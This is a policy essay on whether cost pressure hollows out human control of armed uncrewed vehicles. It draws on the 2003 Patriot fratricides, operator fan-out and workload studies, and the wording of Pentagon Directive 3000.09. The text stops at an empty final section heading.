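# Will budget pressure hollow out human control over lethal force?

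## The dispute over cost and human control of weapons

Uncrewed weapons are armed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with nobody aboard, steered remotely by a person or by software under a person's supervision. Armed forces say that people will keep control over lethal force, but they are buying more of these weapons than they have people to run. Critics expect that, because of this shortage, the rules will still require human control but the people responsible for it will have less and less chance to exercise it. Defenders of present policy answer that law, testing and military discipline set a minimum level of human control that budget offices cannot lower.

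An operator can follow a rule that a human approves each strike whether they control one drone or forty, but with forty they have much less time for each decision. When software marks a truck as a target, an operator with one drone can watch the truck for some minutes, see who gets out, ask a colleague and then decide. If each drone sends a request every twenty minutes (an invented figure), that operator has twenty minutes per request. An operator with forty drones has thirty seconds, less the time spent managing the other thirty-nine.

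### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon's sensors detect something, a person or a program identifies it as a target, and the weapon attacks. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until an operator selects the target and authorises the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, but a supervisor can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon needs no human involvement after someone switches it on. These are roughly the definitions in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, matches them to the US military's three classes of weapon: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous.

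Some weapons can already run fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A new order would be enough to remove the human from such a weapon's loop, without any new hardware.

The labels are also unclear in the case of the forty drones, where software proposes a target and a person has to approve it. Many writers would call that person "in the loop". Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, say "on the loop", following a five-level scale based on Noel Sharkey's work. They reason that when the machine works fast enough, a required approval becomes only a chance to veto the target within a limited time.

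The distinction between real and nominal control matters more than the one about the loop. Control is formal when a rule requires a designated person's decision before the weapon can act. It is only nominal when that person lacks the time, information or power to judge the use of force. Campaigners instead want "meaningful human control", a term the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. States still disagree about what it requires. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that it requires understanding, an ability to intervene and traceable responsibility, and that the mere right to operate a system is not enough. Bode and Watts ask that operators know how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice as well as abort the attack.

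### How cost could hollow out control

The argument that budget pressure will weaken human control starts with the cost of each aircraft. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft costs V a year to own and fly, an operator costs P, and each operator runs N aircraft. Each aircraft then costs V + P/N. When V is large, raising N saves little of the total. But armed forces now want "attritable" aircraft, meaning ones cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them, and as V falls, the operator becomes the larger part of the cost. Cheap aircraft also arrive in larger numbers, while recruiting and training people stays slow. So planners raise N, and the time an operator has for each decision falls roughly as 1/N. They can do this without repealing the rule about human approval, which avoids the row that repeal would cause.

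Budget pressure does not have to shorten the time an operator has for each decision. Planners could hire more operators or leave some vehicles unused. Adding vehicles shortens the time per decision only if requests also increase, and forty drones that mostly watch may burden an operator less than four that constantly send requests for permission to fire. Better software might also filter the requests, though the operator would then depend on the filter. The largest number of vehicles one person can run before performance falls, which researchers call fan-out, has to be measured by experiment.

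Bode and Watts make the main scholarly case for the last step, in which the rule remains in place but humans lose control in practice. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, a class of weapon that at least 89 states operate, and studied in detail four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that decades of added automation moved operators from active control to passive supervision, a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators "often formally retain the final decision", but that decision is often meaningless. Bode and Watts also argue that because no state openly debated these changes, militaries have quietly come to regard the reduced role as appropriate.

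Money is not the engine of their account. Speed and complexity are.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Their fullest example is Patriot, a US Army system in which a crew of two or three in a control van oversees a radar and missile launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

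The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces the error to several causes. The software's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and did not respond when the battery queried it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic. They fired, within their rules of engagement,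 and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. There was no ballistic missile in the area, and the Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

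All this happened under a US law that, Bode and Watts note, has since 1987 forbidden missile defences of this kind to use lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", without defining such a decision. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered the requirement met with "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station". The Army, pleased with Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, cut the training and experience level of its crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado.

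The Patriot case supports the end of the argument from cost better than the beginning, which is that armies put each crew in charge of more weapons to save wages. The Army did not do that with Patriot. It used automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each engagement, and it cut training because it trusted the machine. The nearest thing to a cost motive is an assumption described in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers. Patriot's developers assumed that automation would reduce the need for training, but it increased that need.

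Bode and Watts also chose to look closely at systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their study cannot show how often crews get it right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the same war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, so even a tiny error rate could produce a shootdown. This is a fair defence of the system as a whole, but the board agreed with the critics about control. It said that the operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks that never came, and that operators needed more control.

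### Legal and institutional floors

In this dispute, a floor is a rule or institution that keeps human supervision above some minimum level, whatever the cost pressure. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the US government's version of such a floor. Lawyers review a weapon before it is fielded, testers try it under realistic conditions, commanders set the limits of each mission, and operators monitor the weapon and intervene. All of them remain answerable for the result. On this view, if one operator with forty drones cannot tell fighters from civilians, the weapon should fail its review or its tests. If it passes both, a commander who expects to face an inquiry should refuse to use it that way.

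Commanders have their own reasons to want control. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire on what turned out to be the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He wants software to flag contradictions at such moments but opposes letting it make the decision, at least in close ground combat. One officer's testimony proves little about armies, and he made his error despite having every source of information he could have asked for. But the aftermath of the Patriot shootdowns partly supports him, because commanders gave up the weapon's usefulness in the middle of a war to regain control of it. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing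 without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

Hawley reports that operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the fixes were incomplete and the warnings never reached operator training. When the Army later tested software meant to fix the faults, friendly-fire shootdowns still occurred too often in the trials, and the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Tests can secure a minimum standard only if someone with the power to stop the programme acts on the results.

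A different weakness of accountability is that it may fall on the wrong person. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The prospect of punishment can make an operator careful, but it does much less to restrain whoever decided years earlier how many operators there would be and how long they would train.

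The minimum standards for human control may also be low. The US standard asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) does not mean a human in the loop. A person can assess the setting, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate autonomously. The Lieber Institute article itself concedes that a flexible standard can become "nominal oversight", citing reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target that software proposed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill, approved in committee in June 2026, that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

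### Control at the level of command

A third position rejects the model of an operator approving each strike. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper proposes treating capable machines similarly. It argues that constant human control removes the speed that makes autonomy worth having and depends on radio links that an enemy will jam. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further, arguing that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from other safeguards.

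If this is right, human control depends on whether the orders were clear, the limits were sound and the machine keeps to them, not on how many vehicles each operator supervises. A general does not approve every shot that ten thousand soldiers fire, and nobody calls the general's command nominal for that reason.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a commander who sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it goes ahead, and the commander approves the detour once word arrives. Approval after the fact seems sensible for an ambulance, but it would not help the people hit by a missile strike. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust,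 one of the foundations of mission command among humans, does not carry over to machines.

Patriot also poses a problem for this position. Commanders had limited the batteries in advance to shooting at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, but the software classified a friendly aircraft as a permitted target. Bode and Watts draw the opposite lesson from such cases, arguing that control at the moment of use is decisive and that limits set beforehand cannot replace it.

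### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence would help to decide between these positions, for Patriot or for any other weapon.

One indicator is the operator-to-vehicle ratio in actual use, rather than the advertised or planned ratio. If the hollowing argument is right, each operator will control more vehicles as vehicles get cheaper. The ratio is of little use for Patriot, because the decline was in the crews' experience and training, which a head count doesn't measure.

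Another measure is the number of seconds available for each decision, which is hard to establish. The Ministry of Defence said the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, while Hawley put the time at less than ten seconds. They may have started counting at different points. A minute is short but allows time for a radio call, which ten seconds hardly does.

Another measure of human control is how often operators refuse or override what the machine proposes. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that operators approve whatever it proposes, so the rate is useful only alongside an estimate of how often the machine was wrong. Patriot crews fired eleven times and hit friendly aircraft twice, or 18 per cent of the time. Bode and Watts quote a reporter embedded with the batteries who described screens that repeatedly showed missiles that did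 not exist. Since crews made only two bad shots in the war, they presumably let some of those false tracks pass, which would show real judgment. Measuring that judgment would require knowing how many they let pass.

The last test is whether a rule ever stopped a staffing cut. It bears most directly on the floors, and it is demanding, because a limit that commanders impose after people have died shows both that they can repair a floor and that the floor had failed. On this test, the Patriot case counts against the defenders. The 1987 law was in force throughout the years when the Army reduced its crews' training and experience, and it prevented none of the cuts. Fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that training had still not grown substantially longer and that operators moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

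## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Anyone planning to put one operator in charge of many drones needs an estimate of how many is too many. The usual starting point is the fan-out formula, which comes from work on ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below some acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right, including the time spent working out what is wrong. Fan-out (FO) is

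FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Its fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The operator spends a minute on each of ten robots in turn and gets back to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

In practice, ten is an upper limit, because a person with ten robots has to remember what each one was doing, and the time spent per robot rises with the number of robots. A more capable robot may run longer alone but take longer to instruct, which can cancel the gain. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a robot's performance at a given moment can mislead, because a robot moving quickly toward its goal may be heading into a dead end. The armed equivalent would be a drone that tracks the wrong truck perfectly. By any measure of flying or tracking it seems to need no help, so its neglect time looks long.

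### Waiting for the operator

The formula leaves out waiting. People work through hard problems one at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one of them waits, and it waits longer if the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

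FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes for its minute of help, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

In the experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, and none had operated drones in service. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

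On average, a drone waited 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator was free but had missed the problem. Some operators forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the number of drones they predicted one person could supervise fell by 36 per cent with the veto version and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

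Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The long unnoticed delays matter more, and help from the software could make them worse. One version flagged busy periods in advance and suggested ways to relieve them, but its users became absorbed in tidying the schedule and lost track of the drones.

### A time budget for strike requests

Operators also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit can be used to calculate how much time operators have for lethal decisions.

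If twenty drones each send their operator one strike request every 30 minutes (an invented rate), the 70 per cent limit gives the operator 21 minutes to handle all twenty, or 63 seconds per request. With five drones the operator has just over four minutes per request, and with fifty about 25 seconds. The fan-out formula gives the same result when the 70 per cent limit is added. A drone that needs 63 seconds of the operator's time in every 1,800 has a fan-out of about 29, and 70 per cent of 29 is about 20.

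Real requests would not arrive so evenly, because several drones over the same road will find the same convoy at the same moment. The last column below shows the time per request if they all arrive within five minutes and the operator answers them in that time without a pause.

| Drones | Requests per half-hour | Seconds each, spread evenly, operator busy 70% of the time | Seconds each, all within five minutes, operator busy throughout |
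|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 63 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 6 |

If twenty requests arrive together and the operator refuses to hurry, giving each the full 63 seconds, the last one waits almost 20 minutes, and by then the truck has probably gone.

Operators need spare time even when requests don't come in bursts. If requests arrive at random and each takes *s* seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of *us* / 2(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. With twenty drones and *u* at 70 per cent, each request gets 63 seconds and the average wait is 74 seconds. If a planner raises *u* to 90 per cent, each request can get 81 seconds, but the average wait rises to about six minutes. The idle 30 per cent that looks like waste on a staffing chart keeps many requests from going out of date before anyone looks at them.

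The same calculation can start from the time each decision takes and give the number of drones one operator can serve. If examining a truck properly takes three minutes, the operator can serve seven drones. If 20 seconds is enough, which is the reported time per target in Gaza, the operator can serve 63. So the ratio a planner can defend depends mostly on how long a decision ought to take, which the formula cannot determine.

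### Experiments with larger numbers

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine earlier experiments, eight with uncrewed vehicles and one with air traffic controllers. When software helped with navigation but a person had to approve each action it proposed, one person could supervise four or five vehicles. One person could supervise eight to twelve only when the software handled the navigation or carried out its proposals unless the person vetoed them.

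The figure of twelve comes from a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them in flight to new targets. With 16, their performance and their grasp of the situation became significantly worse. Missiles are also easy to supervise, since they fly one way at high speed and leave little time to do more than pick a target. The comparison across experiments is rough, because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the experiments, and experts generally judged whether performance was acceptable.

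The largest numbers come from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at a US Army training site built like a town, one commander in a virtual-reality headset ran a mix of small drones and wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, often more than a hundred in all. The commander did not steer the vehicles, which planned their own routes. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares the job to that of a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. For a typical play, such as surveying a building, software could also choose which vehicles to send. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*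 (2023) describes another OFFSET team's test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. The estimate crossed their overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 readings, about 3 per cent, and did so in eight of twelve shifts. On a day when important visitors watched and the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, 16 per cent of readings in the first 35 minutes crossed the threshold.

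The number of vehicles was not the main problem. In one shift the commander had more than a hundred simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came earlier in that shift, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get any vehicles to respond. Another overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, as the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active.

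The commanders completed their missions despite a few minutes of overload. Overload would matter more if they had to approve each vehicle's request to fire. If a hundred drones each sent a request every half-hour, an overloaded commander would receive about fourteen in 4 minutes 15 seconds.

Adams and colleagues' result also depends on who the commanders were and what they had to decide. There were only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system, and other team members swapped batteries and watched for safety. The workload figures are also estimates. The team used a modelled value for visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, and stress seems to have raised the readings for physical effort. The most important limit for lethal force is that coded tags stood in for hostile fighters and non-combatants. A robot's camera read each tag and its software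 looked up the meaning, so the commander never had to work out who was a fighter.

A fixed ratio hides the fact that the number of vehicles under one person can change suddenly as some fail or others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. When the swarm grew by two or four drones from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it grew by eight or more, accuracy fell. An operator who copes with sixteen drones may therefore do worse in the minutes after a colleague hands over another eight than if they had been supervising twenty-four all along.

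### Supervision when the link fails

DARPA's other programme in this field, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), was intended from the start to include armed missions. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes a design in which the drones recommend actions and one mission commander approves or rejects them. Programme manager Scott Wierzbanowski says in Air Recognition's *DARPA presents more details on unmanned aircraft equipped with CODE* that existing procedures needed at least one operator per drone, whereas one operator could command several with CODE.

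In the final demonstration, in Arizona in February 2019, six real drones flew with up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA (2019) reports that they met their objectives with communications down and no GPS. In a trial the year before, the drones began under a commander's supervision and continued "without live human direction" when the links failed, according to Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration*.

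That is a success for the software, but it weakens the case for human approval as a safeguard. A commander can approve or reject a drone's proposal only while the radio works. Once an enemy jams it, the ratio of operators to drones no longer matters, and human control depends on limits set in advance. Such limits failed to protect the Tornado in 2003.

### What software can take over

Software can take over some parts of supervising a drone much more easily than others. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the work into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the vehicle stable, the next steers it along a route and around threats, and the outermost manages the mission, including what to do about whatever the sensors find. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the target. Every uncrewed-vehicle experiment in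 their comparison automated the innermost loop, and operators supervised the most vehicles where software also handled the route.

Steering and routing scale well because an extra drone needs some computing power but, if nothing goes wrong, very little of the operator's attention. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. People still set the aims and limits and approve consequential actions, and they can override the system.

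Judging whether a strike is lawful scales much less well. Someone has to decide whether the people in view are fighters, whether civilians are close by, and whether the likely harm to them would be excessive for the military gain. Deciding this for one truck is little help with the next. In 2007 Cummings, Bruni and colleagues thought that automation generally could not supply the judgment and abstract reasoning the outermost loop needs. Software has improved enormously since then, and it can now save the operator time by doing much of the preparatory work, such as finding the relevant footage or counting the people in it. But if a rule reserves the judgment itself for a person, the rule protects that person's thinking time. Software that removes this time has taken over the decision, even if the form on the screen suggests that a person made it.

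One person can direct many weapons without losing control when a single judgment covers many targets, as with a column of tanks in open desert. Thirty pickup trucks in a town would each need a separate judgment. The sensible ratio of vehicles to supervisors therefore depends on the place and the enemy, and a navy facing warships at sea can justify a higher ratio than an army in a city.

Checking what the machines report also takes a person's time. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in an underground robot competition that allowed each team one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement. At its first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong object or location, and the team later added ways for the supervisor to step in. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until better tools reduced it.

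### Too little to do

Operators can have too little work as well as too much. As software improves, a drone rarely needs help, so its operator has little reason to watch it. Psychologists call the resulting decline in attention vigilance loss. Drawing on earlier research, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* how people disengage during long routine monitoring and then must immediately give their full attention to a rare hazard.

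Their own experiment tests only the sudden demand, because a hazard appeared after about ten seconds. Eighteen people monitored a single simulated vehicle, either a car or a drone, while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, for which threats could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated on the side of the threat improved their awareness without adding to their workload. So design can restore some of the awareness that people lose to automation, at least by their own ratings.

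Automation bias is a related failure, in which people accept a machine's proposals without checking them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised teams of four to eight simulated combat drones. The drones' proposals were usually correct, and the operators came to accept them automatically. At higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more things that were not targets. The review attributes the Patriot shootdowns to the same habit, made worse by confusing displays and a veto window of about 15 seconds.

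An operator can easily get into the habit of approving every request. Twenty drones that each send a request every half-hour produce forty requests an hour. If the software is wrong once in a hundred times (another invented figure), the operator receives a mistaken request about once every two and a half hours. Someone who approved everything would be right 99 per cent of the time and finish the work early, but would also approve about three wrong strikes in an eight-hour shift.

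The experiments conflict on whether operators should have to approve each action or only be able to veto it. In studies by Ruff and colleagues that the same review covers, people with up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when the software needed their approval. Cummings and Mitchell found the smallest loss of capacity with the veto version, but they measured how long drones waited, and drones naturally wait less when the system fires unless somebody objects. A planner who looks only at delays would therefore choose the veto. For control over lethal force, the number of wrong shots matters more, and on that measure the evidence favours approval.

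Adams and colleagues found no underload in the OFFSET trials. This is only weak support for high ratios of vehicles to operators, because frequent equipment failures kept the commanders busy and the fixed value for visual workload would have hidden some of the quiet spells. A mature system that seldom failed would give its operator far longer stretches with nothing to do.

### From simulated targets to real ones

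These experiments don't show how many armed drones one person can safely supervise. Cummings and Mitchell's drones started with targets already assigned, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Hunt and colleagues recruited volunteers online, and they point out that software could do most of the monitoring they tested, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. No participant's mistake could have killed anyone, and no enemy was trying to fool the sensors.

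Some of these differences probably make the laboratory figures too low. A trained crew with a modern display should manage more drones than a cadet with two hours' practice on software from the 2000s. Others make the figures too high, especially OFFSET's use of tags, which removed the hardest question. Fear of killing the wrong person might make operators slower and more careful, or narrow their attention, and these experiments cannot show which. Evidence on that has to come from people with real weapons, such as the US Air Force pilots who tried to fly several drones at once and the drone crews in Ukraine.

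Comparisons within an experiment are safer to apply to real strikes than its totals are. Waiting reduces how many vehicles a person can supervise, unnoticed problems can last for minutes, and people come to trust software that is usually right. There is no obvious reason for these effects to disappear when the targets are real. The totals, whether five drones or a hundred, mostly describe how many vehicles a person can keep moving and on task. Neither Cummings and Mitchell nor Adams and colleagues set out to measure how many strikes a person can judge properly. A procurement office would therefore be wrong to cite OFFSET's hundred robots as proof that one soldier can control a hundred armed drones.

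## What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires of human operators

Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on human control of weapons, is a 24-page policy that applies across the Defense Department. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no ratio of operators to vehicles, minimum crew size, time per decision or limit on workload. If the department had set a minimum number of operators for its armed drones, one would expect to find it there.

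Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's design "allow" the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A drone meets that requirement if its controls let an attentive operator study a target. Read literally, the word "allow" means the drone still meets it when the operator has nineteen other drones to look after.

A rule can set a minimum without stating a number, though. For example, requiring drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see limits their speed, even where no speed limit is posted. Several clauses of the directive might work the same way.

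### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the January 2023 revision, Scharre (2023) calls that revision the first major update. According to the news site Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

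Two of the 2023 changes matter for fleets of drones. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operator. The 2023 version drops this explicit ban, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies it. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from the Pentagon's senior review, an exemption that in 2012 was available only for weapons defending people.

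### Clauses that might limit workload

The aim of Paragraph 1.2.a(3) is for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. To serve that aim, the screen and controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern the display, so the same display would pass whether its user had fifteen seconds or five minutes, even though one could argue that nobody makes an informed decision in fifteen seconds.

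Paragraph 2.9.b(7) requires each service to certify that its operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. The certification is tied to the operator, who keeps it when the number of drones under their control rises from four to twenty. The next paragraph requires the services to review training and tactics "periodically" but doesn't set an interval or name an event that would prompt a review.

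These training clauses address the Patriot failure better than they address a rising ratio, but they seem to have done little even for Patriot training. The 2012 version already contained the duty to certify, yet just over four years later Hawley found that Patriot training was still too short.

The most promising clause is the glossary's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such a weapon picks and attacks targets by itself, but its design must let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether an operator can do so depends on what else they are doing.

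One version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulated drones gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each attack. If checking an attack took 7.5 seconds (an invented figure), the operator could check 30 / 7.5 = 4 simultaneous attacks before the time ran out. If twenty drones attacked at once, sixteen attacks would go ahead unchecked.

On a practical reading of the glossary's definition, the operator of those twenty drones no longer supervises them. A manufacturer would reply that the definition concerns design, and that each drone has a working stop button. The directive does not resolve this disagreement or define "unacceptable".

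The glossary also defines "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The services must design weapons to minimise failures, so they have to plan against wrong strikes by overloaded operators. Under the definition, minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An officer who wanted each operator to control twenty drones would cite the words "while meeting mission objectives" in support.

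The directive calls for numbers in one place, where it tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy. It assigns no official to set a minimum for the operator's time or attention.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Besides ordinary testing and legal review, the directive requires senior Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development, when a programme commits to engineering a real product. Before the weapon is fielded, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

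At the first review, reviewers verify, among other things, that the design gives people what they need to exercise judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes" for the weapon. They also verify that attacks will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that the plan for the weapon's use accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second review, they verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment.

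For these weapons, the word "demonstrated" comes close to setting a minimum standard. Reviewers could ask to watch one operator handle the planned number of drones in a mock town full of civilians, and refuse approval if the operator could not keep up. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, called the review "incredibly rigorous". But nothing requires reviewers to run the operator test. The working group that supports them has members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, but it does not include the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who oversees training policy.

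Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review altogether.

| Exempt weapon | What it may attack | What the operator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended to work autonomously | Any lawful target, including people | Select each target or specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous, defending staffed bases or crewed platforms | Materiel only, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks | Stop an engagement before unacceptable damage |
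| Operator-supervised autonomous, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Materiel only | Stop an engagement before unacceptable damage |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force | Materiel only | Nothing specific beyond the general policy |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most here, because it covers a swarm in which software finds the targets and a person approves them. The exemption is sensible enough, since a weapon whose every target is picked by a person resembles the guided missiles that armed forces have used for decades, and ordinary acquisition rules can handle it. The definition lets software find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected and time the shot, but the operator must keep control over the decision to select a target. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous regardless of how long that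 decision takes or how many others are waiting.

The definition's one real limit is that an operator may select a "specific target group" with a single decision, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. A commander therefore cannot save operators' time by having one of them approve all enemy trucks in the morning and leaving the rest of the day to the software, at least while calling the swarm semi-autonomous. An operator must make a separate decision for each group the swarm attacks, though the limit does not ensure the quality of those decisions.

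The exemption also gives companies an incentive to keep human control in name only. Suppose two companies build the same swarm, and both know that one operator cannot properly judge targets for twenty drones. The first admits this, removes the approval step and calls its product autonomous, so it needs two senior reviews if the swarm is to attack people. The second keeps an approval button that operators will press almost automatically and calls its product semi-autonomous, so its swarm can reach the front without either review. A strict lawyer could object that an operator who approves everything does not really retain control over the decision. That is probably the best argument that the directive sets a minimum standard for human control, but someone inside the Pentagon would have to make it.

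### Waivers and secrecy

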